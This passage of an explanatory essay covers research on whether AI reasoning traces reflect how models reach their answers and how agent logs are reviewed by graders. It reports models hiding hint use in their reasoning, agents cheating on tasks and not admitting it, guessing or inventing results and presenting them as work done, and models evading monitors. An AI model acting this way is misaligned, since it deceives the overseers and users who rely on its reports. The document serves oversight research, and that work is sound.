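In the third case, the model wrote its steps from the cosine to the final answer but had worked in the opposite direction. The multiplication is correct, since 5 × 0.8 is 4. The error is in the cosine, which is about 0.755, not 0.8, if the angle is in radians, so the product should be about 3.78.

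The researchers tested this account by suppressing parts of the path. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model's answer away from 0.8. They also changed the number that the user suggested. For the cosine, the model's working led to whatever number the user suggested. For the square root, the model sometimes hesitated over the suggestion but always reached the correct result.

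Anyone who can send questions to a model can repeat that last test, because it doesn't require access to the network. The test would have shown that the model's working followed the suggestion, but not that the model divided by 5 to produce it.

### How much of the computation the method captures

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graphs explain only a small fraction of what happens in the model. The researchers also chose the published examples because the method had worked on them. The examples therefore show that a model can add one way and explain another, but not how often this happens.

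Because the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed, they cannot trace why the model attended to the user's suggested answer. They also had a clear idea of what they might find before they examined the three cases, but an investigator with an unfamiliar trajectory would not. The absence of a lookup or a calculation from a graph is only weak evidence that the model did neither.

The method is also slow. A trained researcher can often spot the key mechanism in ten minutes, but usually needs one to two hours to understand the overall picture, and longer to confirm it. Each graph explains the choice of a single token, while a reasoning trace may contain thousands. Tracing is therefore practical for a few decisive words, such as the 0.8 in the cosine example, but not for a whole trajectory.

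Outsiders can use circuit tracing only on models whose weights they can download. Anthropic published its tools in May 2025 (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) reports tests of a related software library on models with up to 14 billion weights.

### Experiments with hints

Researchers who want rates instead of single examples usually turn to hint experiments, which work much like the changes to the suggested cosine:

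1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the questions on which the model switches to the suggested option.
4. Read the reasoning for those questions and count how often it acknowledges the hint.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, January 2025) applied such a test to questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. When a hint had influenced the answer, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described the hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without training in extended reasoning. The other reasoning models in the study also acknowledged hints much more reliably than the non-reasoning models.

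Later that year, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic published a less encouraging result in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, a visual pattern in the examples, and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it acknowledged doing so 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Both models acknowledged hints less often on GPQA's difficult science questions than on MMLU.

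DeepSeek-R1 scored 59% in one study and 39% in the other. The two groups used different hints and questions, so neither figure is a general rate of honesty for the model. Both figures are also old, since developers have replaced these models several times.

Chance affects the figures too, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose a model switches to the suggested option on 60 questions and mentions the hint on 15 of them, a rate of 25%. If it would have switched on 10 of the 60 without the hint, the hint caused only 50 switches, and the rate for those 50 could be as high as 30%.

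Even if a trace doesn't mention the hint, the rest of its reasoning can still be accurate. The model may have considered each option properly, then used the user's opinion to choose between the last two. Chua and Evans acknowledge that they measured only one aspect of faithfulness.

A hint resembles a leaked answer on a web page. The experiments suggest that a model can follow such a page without mentioning it in its reasoning, so a trace that never mentions a leak is poor evidence that the model ignored it. Less artificial tests also support this. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found that every model it tested for cheating on tasks attempted to cheat. It also reported that the models often did not discuss the cheating in their reasoning and did not reliably admit it when asked.

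### From complete explanations to useful ones

Later researchers used a weaker standard than complete explanation, which they call monitorability. A trace meets this standard if it gives a reader enough information to identify what the model did, even if it omits much of what influenced the answer.

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), measured monitorability with three kinds of test. In intervention tests, the experimenters make a change, such as adding a hint, and a monitor must detect its effect from the model's reasoning. In process tests, the monitor must identify how the model reached its answer. In outcome-property tests, the monitor must decide whether the finished work has a certain property.

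Their score multiplies two rates:

```
score = share of real cases flagged × share of other cases left unflagged
```

A monitor that flags 90% of the real cases and wrongly flags 20% of the others scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything catches every real case but scores zero, because it also wrongly flags all the others.

Monitors did better with the reasoning than with the actions alone, as in OpenAI's tests for GPT-5.4. Most leading models were fairly easy to monitor on these tests, but not perfectly so. Longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor than shorter reasoning. A small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a large one that reasons briefly, and its trace will usually contain more evidence, though this takes extra computing time.

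The kind of task also matters. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared models that reason in text with models that reason in lists of numbers that people cannot read. The researchers tried to detect whether each model had relied on a hint in mathematics and question-answering tasks. Their success depended more on the task and on their access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was readable. One relevant property of a task was whether the correct answer restricts the reasoning that can support it. A difficult calculation has few valid derivations, so a model that copies the result will struggle to write convincing steps, but it can find a plausible argument for almost any option in a general-knowledge quiz.

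Other measures assess the text alone. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rate reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer). Several leading models scored highly on difficult questions. But Claude's account of 36 + 59 would presumably score highly too, since it is easy to follow and omits no step. A high score means that a person could have reached the answer this way, but the model may have reached it differently.

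### Why some steps have to be written down

Despite these results, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think that written reasoning helps a model reach its answer. Most current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers before producing the next one. This limits how many operations a model can carry out in sequence without writing anything. If it writes down an intermediate result, that result goes back in at the first layer, and the model can build on it.

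On a sufficiently hard task, a transformer must therefore use its written reasoning as working memory. Take the earlier example of 847 × 293, which a model might calculate like this:

```
847 × 300 = 254,100
847 × 7   = 5,929
254,100 − 5,929 = 248,171
```

If a model can't hold both products internally, it needs the first two lines to complete the third, and its answer depends on the information in them.

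An experimenter can check this with a substitution test, which changes the first two lines of the reasoning and then has the model complete the answer. The table gives three possible changes.

| Change | If the answer depends on the steps | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning after the first line | Probably a wrong number | 248,171 |
| Change 5,929 to 5,829 | 248,271 | 248,171 |
| Replace both lines with dots | Probably a wrong number | 248,171 |

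An answer of 248,271 would be strong evidence that the model used the altered line, because it has little other reason to write that number. An answer of 248,171 would be as ambiguous as an unchanged answer after someone alters a web page, so the experimenter should also remove the line and check whether the model still gets the answer right.

For the first change, the experimenter must also prevent the model from writing any more reasoning. Otherwise the model can work out the missing line again.

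### What truncation and editing found

Lanham and colleagues (2023) ran such tests on a model with 175 billion parameters in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used eight sets of multiple-choice questions on which they expected reasoning to help, and cut the model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or reworded it.

The results varied widely between tasks. On three of the eight question sets, including two on school science, the model's answers with and without reasoning differed less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, they differed more than 60% of the time. The same model could therefore depend on its written steps in algebra but make little use of them in school science.

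Replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler did not preserve the benefit, so the benefit did not come simply from extra processing time. Rewording the steps did little harm, so the model probably had not hidden useful information in its exact choice of words. Both findings support the ordinary view that when reasoning steps help with a task, they help because of their content.

Larger models depended less on their reasoning for most of the tasks, probably because a stronger model can answer an easy question without writing anything, and writes the steps because it was trained to. The model in the study is several generations old, so the percentages do not apply to current systems. If this explanation is right, though, today's models should need written steps for fewer questions.

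*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites Parcalabescu and Frank's objection that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not how the model works inside. But if an altered number carries through a long calculation to the answer, by far the simplest explanation is that the model used the original line in the same way.

### Necessary steps can still leave something out

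Korbak and colleagues' argument applies to the steps of a calculation, but the trace may still omit other things that influenced the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) demonstrates this with four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families.

The experimenters gave the models difficult medical cases that they could not diagnose without written reasoning, then changed details of the patients. A patient's sex strongly affected the models' diagnoses, but they almost never mentioned its influence in their reasoning. Sex is sometimes medically relevant, so the effect is not necessarily a bias. Either way, a doctor who read the reasoning would not have known how much the patient's sex affected the diagnosis.

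Both findings can be true of the same trace. The model may need its written steps to reach a diagnosis, while the patient's sex, given in the question, affects which steps it writes. Truncating the reasoning would show that the steps matter, but the experimenter would have to change the patient's sex in the question and run the model again to detect its influence.

For a search agent, the detail could be a remembered fact. An agent that recalls a likely answer may search only for that answer and then reason carefully about the pages it finds. Its conclusion depends on the pages and the reasoning, but its memory determined what it searched for. This is one reason a remark like GPT-5.2's about the Django parameter is useful when it occurs.

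### Harder problems without visible steps

Models can now do more work before they have to write anything down. Claude 3.5 Haiku already did this on a small scale when it completed the expression (4 + 5) × 3. Lindsey and colleagues found features for 9 that served as an intermediate step towards 27, although the model never wrote the 9.

By December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute had tested much harder problems. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make AI agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The earlier models in the tests managed only problems estimated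 to take such a student about 6 minutes or less.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces part of this ability to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The researchers measured the quality of prediction as perplexity:

```
perplexity = exp( −average of log P(next token | earlier tokens) )
```

A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining could solve more problems without written reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects more evidence for this relationship. Developers lower perplexity to make their models more capable in general, so they can hardly avoid this side effect by training worse models.

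Changes in a model's design can have the same effect. Draganover cites a press report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times before producing each token. If that is correct, Astra can carry out more steps in sequence without writing them down, and Korbak and colleagues' argument applies only to longer or harder calculations than before.

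OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can give a model more control over what it writes in its reasoning. In its own tests, the institute found that recent models are better at avoiding some kinds of monitor when told to. The OpenAI researchers call both of their measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect reasoning traces to become harder to monitor as models improve.

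Developers may be able to slow the trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes training that makes a model's reasoning more informative to a monitor. This may reduce omitted hints and similar gaps. But a model could learn to write explanations that satisfy the monitor without using them to reach its answers, so experimenters would still need to edit the reasoning and check whether the answers change.

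The trend also changes what an investigator can conclude from a right answer with no working. If a model in early 2025 had immediately solved a 40-minute competition problem, an investigator could reasonably have suspected that the problem was in its training data. A model like Astra may have worked out the answer internally. Changing the numbers in the problem is a simple way to distinguish recall from computation, because a memorised answer will then be wrong. A model that still succeeds must have computed something, even if it learned the method from a published solution to the original problem.

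## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard: reading thousands of logs by machine

Roig (2025) read 900 trajectories by hand for *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*. They came from three open models on ten tasks, such as querying a database or copying particular lines out of a long file. In one recurring failure, a model had a suitable tool but inferred the answer without calling it. Many trajectories ran to tens of thousands of tokens, and reading them took so long that Roig covered only three of almost 60 model configurations, and one in eight of those three configurations' runs on these tasks.

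*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) covers 24 times as many runs. The leaderboard, based at Princeton University, tests agents under the same conditions and publishes their accuracy and cost. The first results came from 21,730 runs by nine models on nine benchmarks in programming, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000 and used 2.5 billion tokens in calls to the models. A person reading 250 words a minute would need roughly 60 working years to read that much, although a lot of the text is repeated because the software resends the earlier conversation with each call.

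The researchers reviewed the logs with Docent, the software Transluce had used to search o3's conversations. GPT-5 read 2,184 trajectories from four of the benchmarks and labelled six kinds of behaviour, including failed tool calls, violations of instructions and shortcuts.

### Shortcuts and guesses behind the scores

In CORE-Bench, one of the four benchmarks, an agent must run the code behind a scientific paper and answer questions about the results. On one paper, o4-mini could not complete the simulations. It wrote in its reasoning that it would "return the most plausible answers", based on how the paper's two main scheduling programs usually behave, and submitted their names. A guess between two names is often right, and someone who compared the submission with the answer key would not know that the simulations had never finished.

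In another run, o4-mini searched the program's text for a chart's axis label without drawing the chart. DeepSeek V3 edited a program to insert values of its own, and GPT-5 calculated results from the data by a method other than the one the task specified. An answer on this benchmark could therefore come from memory, a file, invented values or the wrong calculation.

AssistantBench tasks require several steps of web browsing. GPT-5 flagged runs in which the agent submitted an answer as complete without retrieving all the information needed to support it. For example, one agent found the closest bar and asserted that it had wheelchair access without checking any source. (The published rule has "with" instead of "without", but the example makes the intended meaning clear.) GPT-5 flagged 67.0% of the failed runs and 44.7% of the successful ones.

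When people checked a sample of these flags, 87% were right. If that rate also holds for the successful runs, about 39% of the successful answers lacked retrieval that the task required, not counting any that GPT-5 missed. The label does not distinguish an agent that remembered the missing fact from one that guessed it.

In eight AssistantBench cases, the agent came across the official answer in a research paper or a copy of the dataset on Hugging Face. These cases are better evidence of exposure than of copying, although Kirgis and colleagues later described such agents as copying the answers. In two of the three examples that Kapoor and colleagues published, the agent set the answer aside and continued the task. For the third, they reported only that the agent recognised the dataset as a test for AI agents. An agent may still be influenced by an answer it has decided to ignore.

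In the review, Kapoor and colleagues also found a leak that required no search. TAU-bench tests customer service agents, and its official software included an agent that starts each task with worked examples taken from the test itself. They had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent, and discarded all of its results.

### The case for routine log review

In May 2026, Kirgis and colleagues argued against trusting an agent's score without analyzing its logs. People use a score to infer that an agent has an ability, that the ability will be useful in practice, and that the agent is safe to use. Any of these inferences can be wrong without affecting the score.

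A score can be too high because agents found solutions to cybersecurity exercises in online write-ups or changed the code that graded their work. Scores can also be too low because of errors in grading. A scoring fault understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance on one benchmark by 16%, and overly strict limits on numerical answers understated Claude Opus 4.5's on CORE-Bench by 17%. On usefulness, the paper cites a finding that about half of the passing solutions on SWE-bench would not satisfy the projects' maintainers.

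Kirgis and colleagues tested their approach on the airline tasks of TAU-bench, in which an agent has to follow company policy while a second model plays the customer. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as an answer key that contradicted the policy. They measured how often an agent succeeds at a task five times in a row, averaged over 13 models. Without the faulty tasks, this score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The score on the faulty half must then have been close to zero:

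```
0.5 × 40.0% + 0.5 × x = 20.8%,  so  x = 1.6%
```

The researchers first looked at tasks that nearly every agent failed, so they were less likely to notice a fault that lets wrong answers pass. The corrected score may therefore still be too high.

They also answer objections to log review. One is that better benchmarks would make it unnecessary, but designers cannot foresee every shortcut that a more capable agent will find. Another is that only the result matters. This is reasonable for a user who needs one working program, but a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will do on new tasks, and an agent that copied a published fix may fail on a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

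The remaining objection is that the automated graders are themselves language models, which make mistakes and cost money. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a finished log is much easier than completing the task. That is plausible, but only a comparison with human readers can establish how well a particular grader does it. Their recommended procedure includes such a comparison:

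1. Decide what the review is for. A search for rare, dangerous actions should miss as few as possible, since people can check the flags afterwards. An estimate of how common a behaviour is needs both kinds of error to be low.
2. Confirm that the logs contain everything the grader will need, including the agent's full instructions.
3. Write a rubric, which is a decision procedure in plain language, and compare the grader's labels with labels from people.
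4. Relate the labels to success and failure. If agents take a shortcut only on tasks they fail anyway, it has not inflated the score.

A clear relationship in the last step does not establish a cause. In the leaderboard's data, agents succeeded on 76.7% of AssistantBench tasks when they checked a result against a second source and on 55.3% when they did not. Checking may have helped, but second sources may also be easier to find for easy questions.

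### From a vague question to a rubric

A grader instructed to find "cheating" has to decide for itself what counts. Kirgis and colleagues advise starting with a broad question, reading some logs, and narrowing the question until the rubric covers the cases that cause confusion. Suppose an investigator wants to find answers that an agent presents as looked up although no tool returned them. A rubric might look like this:

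```
1. Does the reply state or imply that the agent looked the fact up?
      No  → no match
2. Does the log contain the full text of every tool result?
      No  → cannot tell
3. Did any result before the reply state or clearly imply the fact?
      Yes → no match
4. Did the user or the instructions supply the fact?
      Yes → no match
5. Otherwise → match. Quote the claim and list the results checked.
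```

The first draft might have contained only the questions about the claim and the tool results. The investigator would then read a sample and find that the draft flagged facts the user had supplied and replies whose sources the logging software had cut short. Steps 2 and 4 correct these errors. The quotations in step 5 let a person check a flag in a minute or two without reading the whole trajectory.

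Two people should label the same sample separately before discussing it. If they disagree about whether a page "clearly implies" a date, the wording is probably unclear, and a language model will be inconsistent too. After the last revision, they should test the grader on logs not used in writing the rubric, because a rubric adjusted to fit one sample will look better on that sample than on others.

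### How well graders agree with people

The table gives the precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases flagged) for graders from the leaderboard and from the airline study by Kirgis and colleagues.

| Grader and task | Precision | Recall | Sample checked by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, broken instructions on AssistantBench | 87% | Not measured | 49 flags |
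| GPT-5, checking of results on CORE-Bench | 100% | Not measured | 31 flags |
| GPT-5, broken instructions on TAU-bench | 94% | Not measured | 36 flags |
| GPT-5, faulty airline tasks | 66% | 92% | 50 tasks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, faulty airline tasks | 73% | 96% | 50 tasks |

The samples are small, so a grader with a true precision of 91% would get 31 out of 31 flags right about once in twenty tries. Kapoor and colleagues did not measure recall because finding missed cases in long transcripts is much harder than checking flags. They also don't report checking the flags for the label that covers shortcuts. People can easily read the eight cases of leaked answers, but nobody knows how many the grader missed.

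The airline figures depend on the labels by Kirgis and colleagues being correct, but people disagree about these tasks too. A group at Amazon had reviewed the same 50 tasks by hand and flagged 24. Kirgis and colleagues flagged 25, including only 20 of Amazon's 24. Claude flagged all four that Kirgis and colleagues left out. If Amazon was right about those four, Claude's precision was 85%, not 73%. On the other hand, Kirgis and colleagues had seen the graders' first labels before making their own, which may have made the two sets of labels more similar.

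Agreement between readers also needs a correction for chance. Two readers who each flag half the tasks at random will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far they do better than that:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kirgis and Amazon:   (0.82 − 0.50)  / (1 − 0.50)   = 0.64
GPT-5 and Claude:    (0.80 − 0.564) / (1 − 0.564)  ≈ 0.54
```

The raw figures of 82% and 80% are close, but the models flagged so many tasks that they would often have agreed by chance. On the AssistantBench rubric, GPT-5 and an earlier Claude model reached a kappa of 0.82. High agreement between two models is only limited reassurance, because both may misread some kinds of log in the same way.

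### When most flags are wrong

A precision figure from one set of logs may not apply to another, because precision depends on how common the behaviour is. OpenAI's graders flagged misstated or invented tool results in 206.8 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. Suppose this is the true rate, and a hypothetical grader catches 95% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of other replies.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
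|---|---|---|---|
| Tool result misstated | 196.5 | 10.3 | 206.8 |
| No misstatement | 997.9 | 98,795.3 | 99,793.2 |
| Total | 1,194.4 | 98,805.6 | 100,000 |

Only 196.5 of the 1,194.4 flags are right, or about 16%. In general, for a behaviour with rate p, a grader that catches a share s of real cases and wrongly flags a share f of the rest has this precision:

```
precision = s × p / ( s × p + f × (1 − p) )
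```

The same grader would have 99% precision on a test set in which half the replies were real cases. A developer who saw only that result could badly overestimate how often a flag is correct in ordinary use.

A second check of the flagged replies can remove most of the false positives, provided the second grader makes different mistakes from the first. The table assumes that the second grader also catches 95% of the real cases it checks.

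| Second check | Real cases left | False flags left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 196 | 998 | 16% |
| Wrongly confirms 1% of the false flags | 187 | 10 | 95% |
| Wrongly confirms half of the false flags | 187 | 499 | 27% |

The last row shows what might happen if the second grader were a similar model with the same rubric. A second check is more useful if it relies on different evidence. For example, a program could compare the numbers in the reply with those in the tool results. People could also read all 1,194 flagged replies, which would take about 100 hours at five minutes each. They would still miss the ten or so cases that the first grader never flagged, and they would have to read about 9,600 unflagged replies on average to find one of them.

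An investigator who wants only the overall rate does not need to know which flags are right. If the grader's error rates are known, the true rate follows from the share of replies flagged:

```
true rate = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)
          = (0.011944 − 0.01) / (0.95 − 0.01)  ≈  0.00207
```

However, the result is extremely sensitive to f. If the grader wrongly flags 0.9% of clean replies instead of 1%, the estimate from the same flags rises by half, to about 313 in 100,000. If it wrongly flags 1.2%, the estimate falls just below zero. Measuring an f of about 1% to within a tenth of a percentage point would require labelling about 38,000 clean replies, far more than in any of the validation samples above. A few dozen confirmed cases can therefore be solid evidence that a rare behaviour occurs, but weak evidence of how often it does.

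### What a log must contain

No grader can make up for a missing record. Each item in the table closes a particular gap.

| Record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| All instructions, including worked examples | Nobody notices answers that leaked into the prompt, as in TAU-bench |
| Full arguments of each call | A sum typed into a browser passes for a search |
| Full result of each call | A reader cannot tell whether the page contained the answer |
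| Times, in order | A search made after the answer looks like its source |
| Model version and settings | A changed model looks like a change in behaviour |
| Reasoning trace | A remark about remembering the answer is lost |
| Final answer and how it was scored | A scoring fault looks like the agent's mistake |

A model's name alone does not identify its version. Kapoor and colleagues found that one company had replaced DeepSeek R1 with an updated model under the same name, so runs before and after the change are not comparable. Another service could send successive calls to copies of a model that stored their weights at different precision. Errors also belong in the log. If an agent exceeds the provider's call limit and the software hides the error, the benchmark records a wrong answer even though the model could not respond.

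General standards for such records exist. In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues mention OpenTelemetry, which programmers use to follow a request through many connected programs, and PROV, a web standard for describing where data came from. Neither standard makes a log complete by itself. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests the full chain from an agent's sources to its answer, though Wang and colleagues do not claim to cover the whole field. The main tools for reading agent logs also use different formats, and Kirgis and colleagues want developers to make these compatible so that one group can repeat another's review.

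### Who can read the logs

Kapoor and colleagues published all the logs from their leaderboard, and the maintainers of SWE-bench and some other benchmarks now release logs with their scores. Companies that develop models have more reasons to withhold their logs, which may contain test answers, trade secrets or users' private information. Kirgis and colleagues propose removing identifying details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. This seems workable for benchmark runs, which involve no real customers. It is harder with conversations from ordinary use, where missing details can mislead a grader. In either case, evaluators need some assurance that the company has not left out unfavorable logs.

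### A disputed enzyme discovery

In September 2026, Anthropic reported in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that Claude agents had made the discovery with only high-level direction from scientists. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues cite session transcripts in which Claude examined DNA sequences and recognised unusual repeats.

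Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Anthropic said that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot access them.

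Anthropic does not appear to have published the transcripts. With complete transcripts, outsiders could read every instruction from the scientists and largely determine how much the scientists guided the search. They could also check whether Claude opened the sequences before it first mentioned the repeats. But the transcripts could not rule out an influence from training. Outsiders could investigate that with Anthropic's training records, or by testing whether the same model describes the enzyme system without access to the DNA data.
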